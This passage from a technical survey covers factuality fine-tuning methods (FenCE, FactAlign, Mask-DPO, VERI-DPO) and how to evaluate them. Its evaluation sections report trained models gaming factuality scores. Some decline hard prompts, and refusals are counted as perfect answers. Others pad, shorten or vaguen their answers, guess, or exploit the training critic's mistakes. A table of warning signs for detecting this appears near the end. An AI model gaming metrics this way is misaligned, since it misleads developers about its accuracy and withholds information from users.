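| Maravik wrote *Mosses of the Western Fjords* | supported |
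| *Mosses of the Western Fjords* appeared in 1909 | contradictory: a library catalog gives 1906 |
| Maravik discovered eleven species of moss | unverified: the documents mention her collecting but no discoveries |
| Maravik taught at the Bergen Museum | supported |

The pipeline now prompts the generator to judge, without documents, whether each of the two rejected claims is factual. It answers "false" for the publication date, so it receives the critique and corrects the year to 1906. It answers "unknown" for the eleven species, so it removes that claim. The revised response has nine claims, all supported.

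The other four responses go through the same steps. Some of their revisions still contain errors, partly because the generator continues writing after each revised passage and can make new mistakes. The ten candidates score as follows:

| Response | Original: supported / all claims | Original: precision | Revised: supported / all claims | Revised: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 12 | 58% | 9 / 11 | 82% |
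| 2 | 8 / 10 | 80% | 9 / 9 | 100% |
| 3 | 5 / 11 | 45% | 8 / 11 | 73% |
| 4 | 9 / 13 | 69% | 12 / 13 | 92% |
| 5 | 6 / 12 | 50% | 7 / 10 | 70% |

The top three candidates, the revised versions of responses 2, 4 and 1, become the SFT targets. For DPO, revised response 2 is preferred to nine candidates, revised response 4 to eight, and revised response 1 to seven, which makes 24 pairs.

One of these pairs prefers revised response 4 to original response 3. Suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then about 7 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 20 times less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for this pair is

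$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,[2-(-3)]\big) = -\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$$

This is lower than the 0.69 at the start of training.

The ranking also shows a weakness of precision as a metric. Revised response 2, with nine supported claims and no errors, comes first, ahead of revised response 4, which has twelve supported claims and one error. Many readers would prefer response 4.

### FactAlign: labels for responses and sentences

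Huang and Chen's method, FactAlign, labels each response "chosen" or "rejected" and trains with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only these labels rather than pairs of responses. A developer can therefore use a prompt even if all its responses are good or all are bad.

A response is chosen if its F1@100 score exceeds 0.75. This score combines precision $P$ with a recall term $R$, which measures how close the response comes to 100 supported claims:

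$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{100}\right)$$

Huang and Chen's printed formula counts all claims in the recall term, but their reported averages fit the version above, which counts only supported claims. A response with 20 claims, all true, scores 0.33, so FactAlign rejects it. At 80% precision, a response needs at least 71 supported claims to pass.

KTO compares each response's log ratio $h(y)$ with a baseline $z_0$, the average amount by which the model has moved from the reference:

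$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_c\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y)-z_0]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is chosen} \\ \lambda_r\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0-h(y)]\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ set the importance of chosen and rejected responses. The loss is the average of $\lambda - v(y)$, where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_c$ for chosen responses and $\lambda_r$ for rejected ones. It falls when chosen responses become more probable than the baseline and rejected ones less probable.

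Because KTO doesn't need pairs, Huang and Chen can apply it to single sentences as well. They treat the prompt and the preceding sentences as the input and the next sentence as the response. A sentence is chosen only if evidence supports all its claims. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{response}} + 2\,L_{\text{sentence}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for responses and 0.5 for sentences, since a sentence has fewer tokens and so a smaller log ratio.

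After one round of training, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% on F1@100 with the sentence term and 73.1% without it, though the term occasionally made training unstable. Huang and Chen then sampled new responses from the trained model and repeated the process, and the score reached 86.5% after three rounds. Training on the same data for several passes made results worse, which suggests that old samples soon stop representing what the model writes.

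The threshold of 0.75 produced about as many chosen as rejected responses, and moving it to 0.65 or 0.85 lowered the score by about 3 points. The training set included general preference data on other subjects. Without that data, the model repeated itself and scored 61.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.7%. Amatya and colleagues left out the general data when they retrained FactAlign and did not reproduce the gain.

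### Mask-DPO: leaving false sentences out of the loss

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, keep the pairs of ordinary DPO but remove the sentences that would send the wrong signal. For each prompt, they take the samples with the highest and lowest shares of correct sentences. A response's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its sentences, so the loss can simply skip some of them:

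$$M_w = \sum_{i\,:\,s_i \text{ correct}} h(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{j\,:\,s_j \text{ incorrect}} h(s_j)$$

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[M_w - M_l]\big)$$

$M_w$ covers only the correct sentences of the preferred response, and $M_l$ covers only the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. Training therefore doesn't promote false sentences in the preferred response or suppress true ones in the rejected response.

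On questions about topics outside the training set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5% with the mask and 68.4% without it, but the model that judged these answers had also labeled the training data. With FActScore as the judge, the difference was smaller, 25.6% versus 23.4%. The mask probably helps, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

Sentences are also a coarse unit for masking. In the Maravik example, the second and third sentences of original response 2 each contain an error. If that response were rejected, the mask would protect only the first sentence, and training would still make the model less likely to say she studied in Copenhagen. A false sentence in the preferred response also stays in the context, so the model still learns to write the sentences that follow it.

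Two other experiments by Gu and colleagues apply to any recipe that uses pairs. First, they varied the source of the responses:

| Source of the responses | Share of correct sentences after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.2% |
| The generator itself | 77.5% |
| A different model, InternLM2 7B | 59.4% |
| The generator, with a reference document for preferred responses only | 39.4% |

Training the model on preferred responses from a generator that had been shown a document made the model worse, even though the document should have made those responses more accurate. FLAME reports the same result from its pilot study.

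Second, when the number of prompts is limited, it is better to cover many topics before adding more questions about the same ones. Training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while training on three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

### Why shorter or vaguer responses win

Precision doesn't measure coverage, so a biography whose only claim is that Maravik was a Norwegian botanist would tie for first place in the example. Extremely short samples are rare, but removing false claims makes many revised responses slightly shorter, so the same difference in length recurs across many pairs.

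According to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, DPO can learn this pattern and produce much shorter answers. To prevent this, the paper pairs only responses that are similar in length and differ enough in precision. Sampling ten responses per prompt and applying both conditions left about 3,700 pairs.

Training that ignores coverage can leave a model stating fewer correct facts, as happened with Mask-DPO. On biographies, the trained model's precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts fell from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, applied to the same base model, reached 38.0% precision and kept 15.9 correct facts. Most users would probably give up 1.4 percentage points of precision for 30% more correct facts.

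Vagueness is harder to catch because length limits and claim counts don't distinguish vague claims from specific ones. "Maravik was born in Norway in the nineteenth century" contains two supported claims, as does "Maravik was born in Bergen in 1871", but the vaguer sentence is much less likely to be wrong.

Rewarding quantity can instead make answers longer without making them much more accurate. FactAlign's labels favor responses with 100 supported claims, and its 2-billion-parameter model went from 67 claims per answer to 135 while precision rose by only about 2 points. Longer answers can also contain filler, meaning true claims that don't address the prompt. Amatya and colleagues studied a method whose reward counts such claims as correct, and 36% of its biographies contained some. Other methods' long answers contained filler about as often, so this reward may have allowed the filler rather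 than caused it.

### VERI-DPO's selection rules

Liu and colleagues' VERI-DPO has the most detailed published rules for choosing pairs of responses that differ in accuracy but not in coverage. It trains a model to summarize hospital stays from patient records, so it targets faithfulness to supplied documents rather than recall from memory. Its selection rules could still apply to any response that a critic has judged claim by claim.

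A small verifier gives each claim one of three labels, which correspond to FenCE's supported, contradictory and unverified. With $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ claims of each kind and $n$ claims in total, the utility of a summary is

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n,12) - 2dn - 2m$$

- $n_A$ adds one point for each supported claim.
- $n_B$ carries the largest penalty, so one contradicted claim cancels three supported ones.
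- $n_C$ carries a small penalty, because an unverified claim may be true.
- $\min(n,12)$ rewards coverage, but only for the first 12 claims.
- $d$ is the duplicated fraction of the summary, so $2dn$ penalizes repetition.
- $m$ counts phrases that are about the summary itself instead of the patient.

Suppose one summary has five claims, all supported, and another has 13 supported claims, one contradicted and one unverified. The first has higher precision, 100% to 87%, but the second has higher utility, 12.5 to 6.25.

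The pipeline samples eight summaries per prompt and keeps a pair only if it meets four conditions:

1. The preferred summary's utility is at least 2 points higher.
2. The two summaries differ by at most six claims.
3. The preferred summary has at most two claims that the verifier labels contradicted and at most one high-margin error flag.
4. The rejected summary has at least one high-margin error flag.

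A high-margin flag marks a claim that the verifier labels "contradicted" with some confidence. The verifier scores each label. To be flagged, a claim must still get the "contradicted" label after a penalty of 0.34 on that label's score, and the score must exceed both others by more than 0.8.

The six-claim limit prevents a summary from winning because it contains fewer claims, and also limits how much a summary can gain from length alone.

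These rules would change the ranking in the Maravik example. If the remaining error in revised response 4 is a contradiction, that response has a utility of 12, compared with 11.25 for revised response 2. Response 4, the longer of the two, would rank first, but the gap is less than 2, so they would not form a pair. FenCE would pair them and prefer the shorter response.

The flags are unreliable. Only about 29% of them mark real contradictions, and they catch about 18% of all contradictions. About 8% of all claims are contradicted, so a flagged claim is 3.6 times as likely to be wrong as an average one, but it is still more likely to be right. Correcting or deleting every flagged claim would therefore damage or remove many correct ones.

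A comparison of whole summaries can tolerate much more noise. Suppose two summaries have 15 claims each, and one has three flags while the other has none. At the rates above, about 7% of unflagged claims are also contradicted, so the flagged summary contains 1.7 real contradictions on average and the other 1.0. Any single pair may still be ranked wrongly, but over many pairs the preferred summaries will contain fewer errors. This assumes that the verifier's mistakes are roughly independent. If it regularly misread one kind of claim, such as dosages, the mistake would recur across pairs and training would reinforce it.

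The selection rules widen the difference further. Liu and colleagues obtained 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. The preferred summaries averaged 0.48 claims labeled contradicted, and the rejected ones 4.77. The preferred summary had fewer such claims in 98% of pairs. These figures come from the verifier that selected the pairs, so they show that the rules worked as intended but not that the labels were right. A control experiment provides better evidence, since DPO on random pairs of the same summaries brought almost no improvement.

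Liu and colleagues also built pairs without the coverage and repetition terms or the claim limit. This improved the difference in contradicted claims between preferred and rejected summaries from 4.28 to 4.75, but the preferred summaries now had 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. The trained model also repeated itself more and stated fewer supported claims. The third and fourth conditions matter less, since dropping them left 82% of the pairs unchanged and a second judge found no clear loss of accuracy.

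A developer would need to adjust these rules for biographies. Liu and colleagues chose the weights for hospital summaries with about 18 claims each, while Llama 3 8B's biographies have about 35. The formula also has no term for relevance, so it could reward true statements that don't answer the prompt.

### Training on a requested level of factuality

The recipes so far fix the balance between precision and coverage during training. Huang and Chen could shift it by changing how many training labels depended on precision and how many on recall, but each setting required a new model. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, instead train one model to follow a level given in the prompt, a method they call Factuality-Controlled Generation. For each person in the training set and each level from 10% to 100%, they proceed as follows:

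1. The model writes a biography without any instruction about accuracy.
2. If its factual precision, checked against Wikipedia, already meets the level, the biography becomes the target as it is.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4 splits the biography into claims. The model's confidence in each claim is the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false.
4. The pipeline removes claims, least confident first, until the precision of the rest reaches the level.
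5. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a new biography, keeping the original wording where it can.

They then finetune the model on all the examples, adding a sentence to each prompt that asks for information the model is, say, 80% confident in. Original response 1 in the Maravik example, with 58% precision, would be the target for every level up to 50%. For 80%, the pipeline would have to remove claims. If the model were sure of a false claim, the pipeline could remove several true ones before it.

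From 450 people, Gong and colleagues obtained 3,302 training examples and finetuned Mistral 7B on them. The table shows how often its biographies of 183 other people reached the requested level:

| Model | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no level in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Untrained, level in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained, level in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

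Asking the untrained model for more accuracy had no useful effect. The trained model's average precision rose with the requested level, but the model still missed the target most of the time. The improvement at 80% amounts to about five more people out of 183, which could be due to chance.

A user who wants 90% accuracy would succeed more often by asking for 100%. Any fully correct biography also meets the 90% level, so asking for 100% would succeed at least 23.6% of the time, compared with 12.6% for asking for 90%. The model has learned to be more careful at higher levels, but its accuracy doesn't match the percentage in the prompt. Gong and colleagues tested only English biographies and one mid-sized model.

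### How many critic calls each prompt needs

Most of the work in building the training set is judging claims. In FenCE, judging five original biographies with about 35 claims each takes about 175 critic calls. The five revisions take nearly as many, because the generator writes new text after each revised passage. The total is about 350 calls per prompt, or 140,000 for 400 prompts. The Maravik responses are much shorter, and judging all ten from scratch would take 112 calls.

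Gathering evidence for each claim takes three calls to a 70-billion-parameter model and one web search, which adds about 1,050 calls and 350 searches per prompt. Deciding whether to correct or remove false claims takes up to 45 short questions to the generator, and making the edits takes up to 45 more calls. Storing verdicts could save some of this work, because five biographies of the same person repeat many claims.

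FactTune needs no searches to compute its confidence scores, but it does need many short answers. With ten biographies per prompt, about 26 claims per biography and 20 answers per claim, it needs about 5,200 answers per prompt. A small model generates these answers, so each takes little compute.

Strict selection requires more verdicts per pair. VERI-DPO judges eight summaries of about 18 claims for each prompt and discards about 30% of prompts, so it needs roughly 210 verdicts per pair, compared with about 15 for FenCE. This comparison somewhat overstates FenCE's efficiency, because its 24 pairs per prompt reuse the same ten responses and so carry less information than 24 pairs from different prompts.

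## How to measure whether the trained model is more factual

A finetuned model can score higher on a factuality test without stating more truths or fewer falsehoods on the topics it covers. It may decline the hard prompts, pad its answers with safe statements, or make the kinds of errors that the critic tends to miss. No single measure detects all of these, so a developer needs several, along with a judge that was not used to select the training data.

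### Measures for long answers

The usual measure of coverage to report alongside factual precision $P$ is recall at $K$, which compares the number of supported claims $S$ (out of $T$) with a fixed target $K$. F1@K, the general form of FactAlign's F1@100, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

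With $K=20$, the Wollstonecraft biography (seven supported claims out of ten) has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1@20 of 0.47. Deleting the three false claims raises precision to 1.0 and F1@20 to 0.52. Deleting five true claims as well leaves precision at 1.0 but lowers F1@20 to 0.18, so F1@20 penalizes very short answers.

Recall at $K$ counts supported claims regardless of whether a reader needs them. A biography could reach 20 supported claims with minor details and never mention the *Vindication*. *VeriFact* (2025) uses reference facts in its evaluation and found, in tests of many models, that high precision doesn't always come with high recall.

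F1@K also leaves room for guessing. As long as $S$ is below $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{F1@}K = \frac{2S}{T+K}$$

An extra claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. For the Wollstonecraft biography, that threshold is 23%. Adding four claims, three of them false, would raise its F1@20 from 0.467 to 0.471 but lower its precision from 70% to 57%.

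Responses without claims cause a different problem, because their precision is 0/0. Amatya and colleagues score them as zero. One method they tested, FAITH, uses reinforcement learning on short questions and left the model giving one-word answers to almost everything. The model's precision on a set of general factual instructions was 10.1% when responses without claims were scored as zero and 78.1% when they were left out. On biographies, it had the highest precision of any model in the comparison but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response.

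None of these measures accounts for how claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built deceptive stories only from true statements and found that claim-by-claim checkers were vulnerable to them. For example, a biography might say that William Godwin published a memoir revealing Wollstonecraft's love affairs, and then that she died at 38. Both claims are true, but the order suggests that she lived to see the memoir, which appeared after her death.

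### Measures for short questions

Benchmarks of short questions, such as SimpleQA, grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model answers $c$ of $n$ questions correctly and declines $a$ of them, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{abstention rate} = \frac{a}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy on attempted questions} = \frac{c}{n-a}$$

A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by attempting fewer. Amatya and colleagues found an extreme case when they tested the released version of KnowRL, another reinforcement-learning method, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% (9 of 449) for the original model to 5.71% (2 of 35) for the trained model, similar to the gain KnowRL's developers had published. But the abstention rate also rose, from 10.2% to 93.0%.

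Overall accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it rises when a model guesses. In the same study, before FAITH training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 34 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, got 154 wrong and declined 812. After training, it declined none and got 49 right and 951 wrong. Its accuracy rose from 3.4% to 4.9%, but it gave six times as many wrong answers.

Combining the two accuracies in a harmonic mean doesn't solve this, because the result, $2c/(2n-a)$, has the same form as F1@K and penalizes guessing just as little. The model with the highest value in the comparison (0.066, against 0.057 for the untrained model) gave 52 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The simplest safeguard is to report all three counts (correct, incorrect and declined) and let readers decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

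### Refusals counted as perfect answers

Becker and colleagues use the name FActScore for a variant that treats each refusal as fully supported instead of leaving it out. On 500 biographies, the model trained with Recall Rewrite scored 76.4 and the one trained on the original human answers scored 34.1. However, the Recall Rewrite model declined 252 of the 500 requests, and each refusal counted as 100 in its average.

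Its average over the 248 biographies it did write follows from these figures:

$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4$$

The total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 with standard SFT to 2,561. The next table applies the same calculation to two more models from the study and adds a third convention, in which a refusal scores zero. Qwen 3 Instruct is Alibaba's finished chat model of the same size. The false claim counts are estimates from the published percentages.

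| Model | Refusals | Score, refusals as 100 | Score, refusals left out | Score, refusals as 0 | Supported claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 33.3 | 5,061 | 9,000 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 43.1 | 42.8 | 42.5 | 5,043 | 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 76.4 | 52.4 | 26.0 | 2,561 | 2,000 |
| Qwen 3 Instruct | 243 | 79.3 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 6,100 | 4,000 |

Recall Rewrite is 42 points better than standard SFT under the first convention and 7 points worse under the last. The first convention also makes Recall Rewrite look almost as good as Qwen 3 Instruct, which stated more than twice as many supported claims. UNIT-cut's improvement is the easiest to interpret because it removed about a third of the false claims while refusals and supported claims hardly changed.

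Leaving refusals out is fairer than counting them as perfect, but it still favors a model that declines the hard names. The remedy is to compare two models only on prompts that both answered. Standard SFT and Recall Rewrite both wrote biographies of the same 248 people:

| Model | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 14.7 | 15.6 | 48.5% |
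| Recall Rewrite | 10.3 | 8.0 | 56.3% |

Across all the biographies each model wrote, the share of true claims was 36.0% for standard SFT and 56.2% for Recall Rewrite. About 12 points of this 20-point difference come from declining to write about harder names, and about 8 from better answers about the rest. Recall Rewrite stated fewer false claims about 215 of the 248 people and more about only 22, but it also stated fewer true claims.

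Most of the refusals were justified, but a single average can't express both this and the loss of information.

Becker and colleagues also exclude claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, while FenCE counts them as not factual. The second original response in the Maravik example has eight supported claims, one contradicted and one unverified, so it scores 80% by FenCE's rule and 89% by theirs. Excluding unverified claims means a model could improve its score by replacing checkable errors with made-up claims that no document mentions.

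### Grading with the critic used for training

Training on a critic's verdicts teaches a model to produce responses that the critic rates as factual, including some that the critic rates wrongly. If the same critic then scores the test, some of the measured gain may come from the critic's mistakes.

VERI-DPO, the method for hospital summaries, gives the clearest figures for this. Liu and colleagues tested it on 120 prompts from 20 patients who were not in the training data. They graded the summaries with the verifier that had selected the preference pairs, and again with GPT-4o, which had no role in training. The table shows the share of claims that each judge found contradicted by the evidence. "Best of eight" means that the untrained model wrote eight summaries and the verifier chose one.

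| Model | Training verifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| Best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% |

VERI-DPO removed 82% of the contradicted claims according to its own verifier, but 45% according to GPT-4o. By each judge's count, contradicted claims fell for 18 of the 20 patients. Supported claims per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6 by GPT-4o's count, so the reduction didn't come from saying less.

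Choosing the best of eight summaries involves no training, yet its improvement shrinks in the same way, from 68% when scored by the verifier to 28% when scored by GPT-4o. A noisy verifier gives high scores both to better summaries and to summaries whose errors it misses. A second judge makes different mistakes, so only the gains from better summaries carry over. Some of the gap may also come from a difference in evidence, since the verifier searched the patient's records for each claim while GPT-4o read only the excerpts given to the summarizer.

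The training verifier was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of the method. When Liu and colleagues removed the rules that protect coverage, the verifier rated 1.6% of claims as contradicted, almost the same as the 1.3% for the full method. GPT-4o rated 8.6% as contradicted without the rules and 7.4% with them.

Liu and colleagues then had two researchers who specialize in clinical text generation each compare 50 pairs of summaries, one from the untrained model and one from VERI-DPO. The researchers saw the evidence but didn't know which model wrote which summary. Of their 100 judgments on factual faithfulness, 56 favored VERI-DPO, 18 favored the untrained model and the rest were ties or other responses. On preserving important information, 47 favored VERI-DPO and 20 favored the untrained model. The two readers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, and neither was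 a practicing clinician. Even so, both preferred VERI-DPO on every question, which supports the finding that it did better, but not the size of the difference.

The gain was much smaller on new data. Liu and colleagues fixed every setting in advance and tested the two models on 1,000 patients from a later dataset from the same hospital system. The rate of contradicted claims fell from 1.94% to 0.93% according to the training verifier, and from 11.17% to 10.22% according to GPT-4o. A developer who used only the training verifier would have concluded that training had halved the errors, whereas GPT-4o's figures show a reduction of about one in twelve.

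### The judge in the FenCE experiments

Xie and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to split the test biographies into claims, then gathered evidence with the same three search tools as in training. They don't name the model that judged the claims.

If the test judge was FenCE, the main comparison favored the paper's own method, because only that method trained the generator on the test judge's verdicts. The competing methods used verdicts from Llama 3 8B. Comparisons between recipes that all used FenCE as the critic, such as correcting every false claim versus correcting or removing each one, would be less affected. Even if the judge was different, training and testing shared a splitter and search tools, and the generator could have benefited from their flaws.

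Two other results in the paper partly address this concern. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 58.9% to 67.1%, according to the benchmark's own finetuned evaluator. On the biographies, precision improved for both obscure and famous people, so the trained generator's habit of declining obscure names can't explain the whole gain. Regrading the 100 test biographies with an unrelated judge would be inexpensive and would resolve most of the remaining concern.

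### Choices in the test that change the score

In their October 2026 study, Amatya and colleagues changed parts of the test while keeping the models' responses the same. Relevance, evidence source, $K$ and judge each affected scores more than any of the five training methods did.

| Change to the test | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims as supported | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on general factual instructions |
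| Check biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Raise $K$ from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Grade TruthfulQA with gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o | Up to a third of the labels change |

These effects apply to models that answer at length, since one-word answers leave little to filter.

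A response can score high for factuality without answering the request. One model, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. Almost every claim was true, so the response scored 0.93 out of 1. Another response, to a request about a humorist named Shaolin, described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Relevance filtering removes such claims, but a human audit found that it also removed many relevant ones, so the drops in the table are upper limits.

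**The evidence source** affects both measured precision and comparisons between models. The untrained model's precision on biographies was 35.1% with web search, but 14.0% with only the subject's Wikipedia article, which supports fewer of the claims. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia alone.

By contrast, Huang and Chen had reported very little effect when they replaced Google search with a Wikipedia retriever in their evaluation of FactAlign. The two versions' counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93. The results are compatible because a correlation shows whether the same responses get high counts under both versions, and it stays high even if one version gives every response a much lower count. Huang and Chen's retriever could also draw on all of Wikipedia rather than one article, and their questions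 covered 38 topics instead of individual people. When Amatya and colleagues retested FactAlign's released model, its gain in F1@100 was 2.7 points with web search and 3.1 with a Wikipedia index.

Evaluators often set the $K$ in F1@$K$ to the median number of claims in the responses they are comparing, so adding a model to the comparison changes the scores of all the others. The lowest value, 5, came from a pool that included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers pulled the median down. The order of the methods barely changed with $K$, but one small gain was statistically significant at $K=20$ and not at $K=23$. Scores with different values of $K$, such as Huang and Chen's F1@100 and an F1@20, are not comparable.

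The choice of judge affects the measured accuracy. The untrained model answered 41.6% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with GPT-4o as the judge and 46.6% with gpt-oss-120b. FactAlign's lead over the untrained model was 1.9 points with GPT-4o but only 0.3 with gpt-oss-120b. Large differences remained with either judge, including FAITH's loss of more than 20 points.

Test questions can also change. FactAlign's released code uses a version of its benchmark that someone regenerated in 2026, and this alone shifts the same model's absolute score by about 19 points. Developers should therefore rescore the baseline under the same conditions as the new model rather than copy its score from a paper.

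### Telling a gain from noise

Scoring the same model twice gives different results. When Amatya and colleagues did this on 64 prompts, the two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +5.0. Some published gains are smaller than that.

A paired comparison removes much of the noise, because some prompts are hard for every model:

1. Have both models answer the same prompts, and score them together with the same judge and search tools.
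2. For each prompt, subtract one model's score from the other's.
3. Draw a random sample of these differences, with replacement and as large as the original set, and take its average.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

With 190 prompts, this procedure gave an interval of 1.3 to 4.2 points for FactAlign's gain of 2.7 points. If several prompts concern the same person, the interval will be too narrow unless the developer averages the results for each person before resampling, as Liu and colleagues did for each patient.

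For questions that are either right or wrong, the equivalent is McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Becker and colleagues found 102 that only the standard model solved and 71 that only the Recall Rewrite model solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Yet Becker and colleagues found no refusals among the answers, only ordinary reasoning errors, and they attribute the difference to variation between training runs.

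That explanation is plausible, and McNemar's test can't rule it out because the test estimates how results would vary with different questions, not with a different random seed for training. Measuring variation between seeds requires repeated training, which few studies include. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once. To compare versions of VERI-DPO, Liu and colleagues trained each one three times. GPT-4o labeled an average of 7.4% of the full method's claims as contradicted across the three runs, compared with 6.4% for the single model behind their main result.

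### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Precision rises but supported claims per response fall | Shorter answers | Report both counts, and F1@K with a fixed $K$ |
| Precision rises and the number of claims stays the same, but names and dates disappear | Vaguer answers | Read pairs of responses from before and after training |
| The score rises along with refusals | The model declines hard prompts | Compare only prompts that both models answered, and report refusals separately |
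| Accuracy rises while the abstention rate falls | Guessing | Count wrong answers |
| F1@K rises along with unsupported claims | Padding with guesses | Report unsupported claims per response |
| Responses about obscure people score very high | True statements about something else | Filter for relevance, and read the highest-scoring responses |
| The gain is much larger under the training critic than under another judge | The model has learned the critic's mistakes | Use a separate judge and a blinded human comparison |
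| The untrained model's score differs from its published score | Different prompts, evidence, $K$ or judge | Rescore every model in the same session |
| The better model depends on the evidence source | One source lacks evidence for many true claims | Report both sources, and audit a sample of rejected claims |
| The gain is only a few points | Noise in scoring or training | Compute a paired confidence interval, and train with several random seeds |

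## Which gains have been reported and which were reproduced

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the groups that developed them. Two studies from 2026 provide a partial check. Becker and colleagues trained one model on five versions of the same dataset, two of which they built with their own methods. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods that other groups had published.

### FenCE's results

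Xie and colleagues randomly divided 500 names from the FActScore dataset into 400 for training and 100 for testing. They compared FenCE with four alternatives, which also sampled five responses per prompt but took their verdicts from an untrained model instead of FenCE's critic. The TruthfulQA columns in the table give the share of answers that were both truthful and informative.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: supported claims | Llama 3 8B: unsupported claims | Llama 3 8B: precision | Llama 3 8B: TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B: precision | Llama 2 7B: TruthfulQA |
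|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.83 | 17.16 | 50.96% | 58.89% | 38.57% | 38.83% |
| SFT on the best response | 20.05 | 18.13 | 52.52% | 59.17% | 40.83% | 45.52% |
| Self-Eval-SKT | 18.69 | 14.22 | 56.80% | 61.88% | 43.73% | 48.65% |
| EVER | 20.25 | 15.16 | 57.18% | 63.01% | 42.66% | 51.07% |
| FactTune | 18.77 | 13.34 | 58.45% | 64.58% | 46.60% | 52.48% |
| FenCE | 20.40 | 10.79 | 65.41% | 67.14% | 55.43% | 56.47% |

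FenCE reduced unsupported claims in Llama 3 8B's biographies by 37% and increased supported ones by 14%. For Llama 2 7B, unsupported claims fell by almost half, from 17.04 to 8.72 per biography, while supported claims hardly changed. The 14.5-point gain in precision therefore didn't come from stating fewer facts. It is also too large to be sampling noise, at nearly ten times the 1.5-point standard error estimated earlier for 100 test prompts.

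FenCE scored 7.0 points higher than FactTune on Llama 3, but part of that lead came from its critic rather than its training recipe. FactTune reached 60.9% when it used FenCE's critic, and the remaining 4.5-point gap comes from revising the responses.

The trained generator also wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones, which affects the main reported percentage. The published percentages are all supported claims divided by all claims (20.40 out of 31.19 is 65.4%), so long biographies count for more than short ones. Suppose a model writes 30 claims about a famous person, 80% of them true, and 30 about an obscure person, 20% of them true. Its precision is 50%. If it then writes 40 claims about the famous person and 10 about the obscure one, its precision rises to 68%, although it is no more accurate about either.

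However, Xie and colleagues found higher precision at every level of fame, and the improvement was larger for the kinds of facts the untrained model got wrong most often. Computing precision for each person and then averaging would show how much of the 14.5 points remains.

For TruthfulQA, the models were trained on three questions from each of the benchmark's 38 categories and tested on the other 703. FenCE beat FactTune on Llama 3 by 2.6 points, about one standard error if the two models' answers were independent, so the difference could be due to chance. FenCE's 8.3-point gain over the untrained model is less likely to be. But on both benchmarks the training prompts closely resembled the test prompts, so neither result shows whether training on one subject makes a model more accurate on others.

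### Five versions of the same SFT data

Becker and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B on about 3,500 Open Assistant prompts and varied only the answers. Standard SFT used the human answers, and UNIT-cut and Recall Rewrite filtered them. FLAME used the model's own answers for factual prompts, and Evidence Rewrite filtered such answers. They tried only standard SFT and Recall Rewrite on a second open model, OLMo 3 7B. The percentages below exclude refusals.

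| Model and training data | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share supported | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Qwen, FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
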